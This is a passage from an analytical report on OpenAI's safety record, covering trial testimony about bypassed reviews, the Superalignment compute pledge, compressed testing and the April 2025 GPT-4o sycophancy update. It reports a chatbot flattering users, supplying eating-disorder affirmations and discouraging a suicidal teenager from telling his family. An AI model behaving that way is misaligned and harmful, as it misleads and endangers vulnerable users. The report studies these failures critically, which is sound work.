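Molo gave a different version in his questions to Schizer, asking the expert to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer is not evidence that the conduct took place. If the *New Yorker* has identified the model correctly, the testimony of Murati, who dealt with the matter, contradicts the assumption that there was no review, and the review took place, though it nearly did not.

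Her testimony is also narrower than many headlines suggested, because Altman's statement could have been untrue without being a lie. He may have misunderstood legal advice or repeated an early opinion that Kwon later changed, and Peters reports Kwon's position only through Murati. Her account still carries weight because she spoke from direct knowledge and, as Dupré (2026) stresses in *Under Threat of Perjury*, faced prosecution if she lied. Murati has since founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, which gives her some interest in seeing OpenAI embarrassed, but she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, so she is hard to dismiss as an old enemy.

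In the reported parts of his cross-examination, Altman responded to the general charge of dishonesty but not to this incident. When asked whether he had misled people he did business with, he said, "I do not think so." Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". The reported testimony of Murati and Schizer does not describe any harm from the model.

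### The dismissal of Altman

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, announcing that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and had hindered its ability to do its job. They did not cite a safety review, but the disputes over reviews were among the matters on which directors thought they had been poorly informed.

McCauley described three "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior colleagues. Some complaints came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director. A lawyer read part of his 52-page memo aloud in a deposition, including the charge that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying". The *New Yorker* also saw notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), some directors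 took the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted with his role.

Most of the magazine's examples from these papers have nothing to do with safety. Altman allegedly offered the same job to two people and told contradictory stories about who would appear in a live broadcast. He also allegedly dissembled about safety requirements, but the magazine found no single document that would prove the whole case. Directors had also been upset over the launch of ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that they "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is hardly a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

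The disputed reviews therefore contributed to Altman's dismissal as examples of a wider problem with candour. The directors did not remove him for releasing a dangerous model. Murati, whose evidence about the reviews is the most damaging to him, pressed the directors for a fuller justification for the dismissal and feared that the company would fall apart.

Hundreds of employees, including Sutskever, signed a petition for Altman's return, and he was back within days. McCauley and another independent director resigned. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she worried about the replacements because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience". In December 2023, OpenAI announced a Safety Advisory Group that would send its reports to management and the directors at the same time, ETV Bharat reported, so that the directors would no longer rely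 on the chief executive alone for that information.

An independent inquiry could have established what happened with the reviews. Two new directors, Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, had promised to look into Altman's conduct. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the *New Yorker* article, the inquiry dealt only with narrow questions of possible crime, and OpenAI never released a report. Altman told the magazine he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the inquiry. An anonymous person with direct knowledge called that an "outright lie".

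### What the jury decided

The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk said he would appeal.

This outcome does not settle the disputes over the reviews, because the jury made no finding on whether Altman had told the truth about them. Even a verdict on the substance might not have shown much about safety. The claims against OpenAI were breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and either side could have won whether or not anyone had skipped a review.

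The sworn evidence at the trial about OpenAI's attitude to safety was mixed. Campbell said the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products during her years there. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and OpenAI director, testified, "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety." He said about 200 people worked on safety. But Kolter joined in August 2024, after all three disputes, so he can't say from experience how Altman handled them.

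OpenAI's lawyers also attacked Musk's claim to be the defender of safety. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified about a 2018 staff meeting at which Musk said he was leaving to pursue advanced AI elsewhere. When Achiam objected that racing ahead would be unsafe, Musk called him a "jackass". Under cross-examination, Achiam acknowledged that he held a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million. The episode has no bearing on GPT-4, but it is a reason not to treat the plaintiff's account of OpenAI as disinterested.

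### Commercial pressure and its rivals

Musk's side attributed these events to OpenAI putting money before its mission. Microsoft wanted OpenAI's models for its products, and in 2023 it invested another $10 billion. The *New Yorker* reports an earlier clash in which the partnership appears to have prevailed over a safety promise. OpenAI's charter said that the company might one day stop competing with another lab and help it instead. While OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's first investment, Amodei made this clause the first of his safety demands, and Altman agreed. Amodei then found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and finally made a colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman told the magazine that he did not remember this.

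That story makes commercial influence over the later reviews more plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone skipped or misreported a review to help sales. Murati's reported testimony includes no motive for what Altman told her about the legal department. The India test came before OpenAI had sold GPT-4 to the public, so the model's success cannot have caused it, though expected sales and a large investor's plans may have.

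A mistake by Microsoft is a reasonable explanation for the release in India. A product team may not have known that the review was unfinished, or it may have known and gone ahead because it was in a hurry to get the model into Bing, which would make the error a result of commercial pressure. The *New Yorker* passage does not say which. Altman testified that if OpenAI held back some research for safety reasons, Microsoft would not get to sell it either. That right offers little protection if Microsoft already has the model and does not wait for OpenAI's decision. Whatever went wrong at Microsoft does not explain why Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors.

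Poor communication could account for that silence and for the conflicting versions of the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo. The fact that all three errors favoured release is only weak evidence against this explanation. Careless staff should sometimes send a model to a review it does not need, but even if mistakes were equally likely to go either way, all three would favour release one time in eight. The cases are also not a random sample, because former directors would have had no reason to complain about an unnecessary review.

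Murati offered a different explanation, saying that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". She said he told different people opposite things and set executives against each other. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that both Altman and Musk faced such criticism at the trial. If Altman behaved the same way over job offers and broadcasts, he did not need a commercial motive to do so over safety reviews. People on a call after his dismissal told the *New Yorker* that when directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman did not recall the remark, though Mowshowitz notes that he did not deny it.

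Of these explanations, unreliable management has the most direct evidence, because people who worked with Altman gave sworn testimony supporting it. Commercial pressure may also have contributed. An executive who tells people what they want to hear will be under more strain when an investor is waiting for a product, and a review is easy to dismiss when nobody can yet point to a fault in the model. But this is an inference, and neither the testimony nor the *New Yorker*'s reporting on the three disputes includes a message in which someone put a launch date or a sales target ahead of a review.

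The GPT-4 Turbo case is also evidence against a simple version of the commercial theory, in which commercial responsibility reliably makes executives careless about reviews. Murati oversaw OpenAI's product teams as well as its safety teams, and Antena 3 describes her as the company's main contact for the partnership with Microsoft. Yet she checked the exemption with Kwon and sent the model to the committee.

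## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute for alignment research

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute to research on controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team leading that research. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never got anything close to the promised amount (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The case tests the prediction that long-term safety research would lose out to products in the competition for compute.

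### The Superalignment team

OpenAI set out its plan in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. At the time, OpenAI trained its models using people's feedback on their answers. The company expected this to fail with superintelligence, a hypothetical AI much smarter than humans, because people could not reliably supervise it. OpenAI warned that such a system could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade.

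OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. AI systems would help people evaluate the work of other AI systems, and software would search models for bad behaviour and for problems in their internal workings. OpenAI would also deliberately train misaligned models to check whether its tests caught them. The plan depended heavily on compute because machines would do most of the research.

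Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the new team and aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

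### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

OpenAI allocated compute through a regular budget that it reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could request extra GPU time, called "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team's regular budget was far below the promised 20% and that senior managers routinely refused its flex requests.

Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. The sources said that other executives, including Murati, took part in the decisions. If they are right, Murati, who had insisted on a review of GPT-4 Turbo, helped deny another safety effort compute it had requested. Murati, McGrew and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

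The team still published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model successfully controlled a stronger one. This was a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. But one source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman came back. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's compute problems grew worse after that. Without Sutskever, the team had nobody with enough influence to argue successfully for its share. Another source disputed this, saying the team had been short of compute from the start.

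Sutskever formally left in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation two days later. In posts on X, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the remaining members of the team of about 25 that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other work.

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned that April, estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained at OpenAI. He did not think the departures were coordinated, and told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI*: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." His count is informal, and he had become a critic of the company.

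Two years later, the *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share of OpenAI's compute at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

### What 20% could have meant

Even the team did not know how much compute it was supposed to receive. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. The company could have meant 20% of its July 2023 compute in each of the four years, or 5% in each year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

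All three versions refer to a fixed stock, "the compute we've secured to date", while OpenAI's total kept growing. Suppose the total triples every year. Then the share of OpenAI's compute that goes to alignment in year n is

share = part of the 2023 stock used that year ÷ 3^(n−1)

| Year | Total compute (2023 stock = 1) | 20% of the stock every year | 5% of the stock every year | 1% for three years, then 17% |
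|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 3 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 9 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 27 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| All four | 40 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Under the most generous of these readings, OpenAI would keep its promise by spending 2% of its compute on alignment over the four years. Many people understood the pledge as a fifth of everything OpenAI had, and US senators later asked the company about "20 percent of its computing resources". A fifth of everything would have been 8 units in the table, ten times the amount under the most generous reading and 40 times the amount under the other two.

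The tripling is an assumption. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier, so its compute was growing faster than the world's. If OpenAI's compute had doubled each year instead, a fifth of its 2023 compute would still have made up only 2.5% of its total by the fourth year.

The pledge also left unclear whether "secured" compute meant only the chips OpenAI was already using or also those it had ordered but not received. It did not specify whether the compute would be taken from serving customers or from work on more capable models, name anyone to check the figures, or set a penalty for missing the target. Because the four years do not end until July 2027 and OpenAI had promised no minimum for any single year, it could refuse every request for compute in 2024 and still claim to be on course.

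A late start would defeat much of the purpose, however, because safety research has to produce results before dangerous systems arrive. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute between customers, safety research and research on new capabilities. In the baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the initial danger is smaller, the chance falls from 25% to 14%. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

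The *New Yorker*'s 1% to 2% is also hard to compare with the pledge, because it could be a share of the 2023 stock or of OpenAI's total compute at the time. If the total was tripling yearly, by May 2024 it would have been about two and a half times the 2023 stock. Two per cent of that total would equal 5% of the 2023 stock, enough to meet the 5%-a-year version of the pledge. But old chips do less work than new ones, so if the magazine's sources were counting chips, the team's share of the computing power was even smaller. The figure supports the complaint that the team got little compute, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the literal promise.

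### OpenAI's replies

In a 2024 letter to the senators, OpenAI said it continued to uphold its commitment, which it described as dedicating at least 20% of the compute it had secured to "AI safety over a multi-year period". According to the letter, OpenAI had meant the compute for safety work throughout the company from the start, rather than for a single team. Altman also said publicly that OpenAI was upholding the commitment.

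The original announcement partly supports this. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute". However, it promised the compute for "superintelligence alignment" and said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. The letter referred to AI safety in general instead of superintelligence alignment, and to "a multi-year period" instead of the original four years. If OpenAI counts routine safety work on its products towards the 20%, the promise is much easier to keep than the original one. The letter gave no figures for how much compute any team had received.

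OpenAI's leaders also had a different view of how to do the research. After Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman called for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. According to Kahn, their approach put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. OpenAI said it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes suggests that this change may be sensible but finds good reason for scepticism.

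Spreading safety staff across teams can be reasonable, because researchers who work next to the people training a model can spot problems early and get them fixed. Kokotajlo confirmed that some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work. But each of them now answers to a manager with other goals, and outsiders find it even harder to see how much compute the work receives.

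Leike's posts are the best evidence that commercial pressure was to blame, because he led the team and criticised OpenAI under his own name. But he did not identify a product that received chips his team had requested, and Kahn's sources do not appear to have done so either. It is also not known how often OpenAI refused flex requests from other research teams. If it refused most of them, its refusals to Leike's team may reflect a general shortage of chips rather than a low regard for safety.

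The team's link to Sutskever probably hurt it too, but that may not be the whole cause, because one source said the shortages began before the board crisis. Executives may also have thought the research was a poor use of compute. Goldman notes that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered fears of AI wiping out humanity overblown, and a manager who agreed with them could have refused the team's requests without thinking about sales. But OpenAI had publicly argued the opposite, so this explanation would make the original pledge look worse.

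### The exit agreements

Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in OpenAI or both. The company had required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it. If they broke the agreement, or even acknowledged that it existed, OpenAI could take back their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. It told employees that they would also lose these shares if they refused to sign, and because the company was growing fast, the shares could make up much of their wealth.

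Vox reported these terms in May 2024, around the time the Superalignment team broke up. Altman replied on X that he had not known about the provision for taking back shares and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never used it and was correcting its paperwork, and he invited former employees worried about their agreements to contact him. In May and July, OpenAI assured current and former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whatever they had signed.

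OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees who wanted cash relied on tender offers, which are share sales arranged by the company. The senators asked OpenAI to commit to removing any terms that could punish critics by excluding them from these sales. In its letter, OpenAI repeated that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but it did not answer their question about tender offers. OpenAI had also withdrawn the threat to vested equity by its own choice, which protects employees less than a whistleblower law would.

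These terms help explain why so few people described the compute shortage openly. They don't confirm the anonymous accounts, and readers still can't tell whether Kahn's sources had grudges or saw the budgets themselves. Kokotajlo also told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence.

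### What labs disclose about safety compute

No frontier lab appears to publish a share of compute for safety that outsiders can verify. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined even to say how many of their staff work on safety, so the research firm Glass.ai searched public profiles. It found 373 people working full time on safety, about 3% of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the count was too low but offered no alternative, and xAI did not reply. Anthropic argued that safety was part of every key team's work, and OpenAI had made a similar argument about its compute.

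In September 2026 Anthropic went further, proposing in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that labs report how they divide their computing power, and releasing figures of its own. Safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and evaluation as examples of what counted as safety.

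News outlets disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* reports it as the share of compute for AI-led research that went to safety, which would mean that AI-led research devoted twice as large a share of its compute to safety as Anthropic's research as a whole. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports it as the share of all research compute that AI-led work used, in which case it doesn't measure safety work.

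Anthropic's 6% covers only one week and leaves out the compute that serves customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example of how much such a percentage depends on what is counted. A lab uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable and 4% for other research, such as safety. The rest serves customers, runs the classifiers that monitor for misuse or sits idle. The lab could truthfully say that non-capabilities research takes 4% of all its compute or 6% of its research compute. If it added the classifiers, which use another 4%, it could report 8% of all its compute. OpenAI's 20% was a share of all the compute the company had secured in 2023, so neither the 6% in this example nor Anthropic's can be compared with it directly.

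Labs also have no standard definition of safety work. Training a model on human feedback can make it both safer and easier to sell. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider the boundaries too fuzzy to classify everything perfectly. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let a lab pass off capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen propose that labs log every computing job and let an outside auditor check the totals, but they warn that a company could still mislabel its work or use outside compute.

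Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to internal data comparable to what its own risk staff have. They would monitor measurements such as the split of compute, which would let outsiders check the 6% figure for the first time.

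## GPT-4o: shorter testing and the update that flattered users

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until August 2025, while ChatGPT grew to hundreds of millions of weekly users. OpenAI launched the model within days of Sutskever's and Leike's departures. Critics say that staff rushed its tests for catastrophic risks in 2024 to meet a launch date, and that a year later managers released an update that some of the company's own expert testers had doubts about. OpenAI disputes the first charge and has conceded the second.

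### A week of tests before the launch

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Three anonymous sources told the Washington Post in July 2024 that some of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the new tests. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. OpenAI's leaders had already chosen a May launch date, and employees had received invitations to a launch party before testing began.

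A representative of the team that ran the tests, also anonymous, agreed that testing had taken a single week and that the timing was "squeezed", but he thought a week was enough. His team had rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests turned up anything alarming. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

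The fallback plan was sensible because reviewers could reject the final version without cancelling the launch. But it also meant that OpenAI expected to release some version of GPT-4o on the chosen date. The team warned the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends for or against release, that the group would have limited time to analyse the results, so it could easily have missed a subtle problem.

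Other testing lasted longer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers tried various versions between early March and late June 2024, although the last weeks of that period came after the launch. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and none of the Post's sources claimed that the tests missed a catastrophic capability. The representative recalled his team saying "Let's not do it again," and OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

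### From six months to days

The following April, the Financial Times reported that testing had become shorter still. Eight staff and outside testers of OpenAI's models said they now had days for work that used to take months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, but testers had less than a week for some newer models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one of the testers called this "reckless". METR also said it had "relatively little time" with o3, a new reasoning model, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*.

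OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A little arithmetic supports him up to a point. If a fault appears in a share p of conversations, then

chance of seeing it at least once in n test conversations = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault appears once in 1,000 conversations, testers have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000. People would need weeks to hold that many conversations, but software can run them in hours. A lab with good automated tests should therefore need less time to test each new model, so GPT-4's six months of testing is a poor standard for later models.

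The formula works only if someone recognises the fault when it appears, and automated tests look for faults that somebody has already thought of. TechBriefly notes that testers found some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities only after two months. Some tests are also hard to speed up. To estimate how much a model could help a determined attacker, testers fine-tune it, or train it further, on specialist material such as biology, which takes custom data and outside experts. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models for this purpose. OpenAI answered that no standard required fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly.

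According to the same report, testers often worked on checkpoints rather than the models OpenAI released. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. Testing a late checkpoint is reasonable if the model scores far below any dangerous threshold and little changes afterwards, but it is much riskier if a few late adjustments can change how the model behaves.

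The testers blamed competition for the shorter deadlines. This fits the prediction that labs test for less time as rivals catch up, but it is the testers' interpretation of management's motives.

### The April 2025 update

On 24 April 2025, about two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. When someone jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Fortune pointed out that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already included an instruction to avoid it.

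In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes in unusual detail how its own review failed. By then the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers test many small changes separately, combine them into one model and evaluate the result. In reinforcement learning, they combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful.

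The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and gave it fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
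| Trial with a small number of users | Users liked the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the launch process |

OpenAI also ran safety tests, but most of those that could block a launch checked whether a malicious user could get help from the model. Flattery harms the person asking, who usually has no bad intentions. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

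Managers therefore had to decide whether good numbers outweighed a few experts' unease. They launched the update because of what OpenAI calls "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". The company now describes that decision as "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a less forgiving account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Staff called the candidate update HH. Four employees said that users in the trial preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests and that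 some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts might be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. If managers knew what the channel was about, they overruled a specific warning rather than a vague feeling.

Running the same tests for more days would probably not have changed the decision. The experts noticed the fault in the time they had, and a sycophancy test, which the review lacked, could have been short. The review failed because managers gave a favourable user trial more weight than the experts' judgement.

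By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had seen enough complaints to act. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. That version, known internally as GG, was milder but still sycophantic, and hundreds of millions of people were left using it. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had described on X as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding.

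OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and personality faults as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good. It also promised sycophancy tests, more weight for hands-on testing and, for some launches, an early trial with volunteers. On paper, these improvements address the mistake directly. However, OpenAI's managers still decide when a tester's doubts are serious enough, and the company did not say that anyone independent would check whether they follow the new rule.

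### How a model learns to flatter

Engineers combine the reward signals into a single score for each answer. A simplified version with two signals is

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

where w is the weight on approval. Suppose a frank answer about the cereal cafe scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The numbers are invented, but they show how a modest change in the weights can reverse what the model learns.

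| Weight on approval | Reward for the frank answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Below 40%, training favours frankness, and above it, flattery. After many thousands of scored answers the preference becomes a habit that carries over to questions the engineers never used, including questions about medicine or suicide. In one test, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations in praise of hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

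The user trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Training had just pushed the model towards answers that get good ratings, so high ratings in the trial couldn't show whether the answers had become better or merely more pleasing.

Averages also hide rare harm. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, a trial with 10,000 people would include about seven of them. A person who believes ChatGPT has confirmed a great discovery is also unlikely to click thumbs-down.

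OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' preferences from the beginning. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report, describes a method that staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this data did little better on OpenAI's own tests of science and reasoning, but far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the one they like. Some staff had warned that overusing such data could make a model unsafe.

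The gap between the two results should have made managers wary of treating approval as a measure of quality, although people can have good reasons, such as clearer writing, to prefer an answer that would not score higher on a science test. Approval was also a commercial measure. OpenAI tracked GPT-4o's contribution to daily users on internal dashboards and promoted the figures to staff at meetings. One person who worked on the model called the user data's effect on engagement "a 'wow' bump".

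OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said the company planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that users soon find irritating, but not much with flattery they grow attached to.

### Harm to users and the lawsuits

In March 2025, a month before the HH update, Altman and other leaders began receiving strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human had. At the time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

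One of the dead was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager. He began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and killed himself in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and eventually gave him practical instructions. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August. The HH version was in use for only a few days at the end of April, so those conversations began with an earlier version. If flattery contributed to this and similar cases, the versions OpenAI kept in service matter more than the one it withdrew.

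By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports that a man with bipolar disorder sued in July 2026 over his suicide attempt, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his manic thinking. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three further suits on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The plaintiffs in these suits still have to prove that ChatGPT caused the harm.

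OpenAI's admissions are firmer but narrower evidence. After the Raine family sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In October 2025 Altman said publicly that a model like GPT-4o could make psychiatrically fragile people worse. That month OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

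Those percentages do not show how many people the chatbot harmed. Among 800 million users, some would be psychotic or manic in any given week even if they did not use it. OpenAI argues that the extent to which AI causes such crises is still unknown. A month-long study it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also leaves the cause unclear. Among 981 people who used ChatGPT daily, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or they may have used it more because they were already lonely. Either way, the finding is awkward for OpenAI because it counts frequent use as success.

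### Engagement targets and the "code red"

OpenAI had not always tracked how often people came back. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, recalled that researchers objected when the company hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. OpenAI says that it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people return to a product because it is useful.

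GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It was less flattering, and many users disliked it. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to staff, telling them that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Four employees with access to the message said he wrote that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

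On 1 December Altman went further and declared a "code red" after Google's new model, Gemini 3, beat OpenAI's best on several benchmarks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported the next day that he had told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT and delay other work, including agents and advertising. According to the Journal, he called in his memo for a place at the top of LM Arena and for "better use of user signals", the same kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

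OpenAI replied that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced such feedback with expert review and extensive tests. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told Bloomberg that the company had declared code reds before, whenever it wanted everyone to focus on one goal. User ratings are useful in moderation, since a thumbs-down often marks a real mistake. But outsiders can't see how much weight OpenAI now gives them, so they can't verify that the limit is still in place during the new push.

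The code red also shows that commercial pressure can push a company to put user growth ahead of immediate revenue, as when Altman postponed advertising to win users. He had reason to worry about user numbers, because ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Executives also overruled employees who wanted to delay the next model, GPT-5.2, but those employees wanted time to improve it, and the Journal does not report that OpenAI skipped any safety test.

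### Protests and retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately cut off access to GPT-4o. Users protested so strongly that Altman soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. One user told him that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend and companion". Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from that week. About a third described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22% referred to it as a companion, the Free Press Journal reports.

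When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, it was selling access to a model it had already replaced with a safer one. OpenAI said it did this because subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Many of them no doubt used it harmlessly for writing or brainstorming. But a user's strong wish to keep the model, like a thumbs-up, is poor evidence that the model was good for that user.

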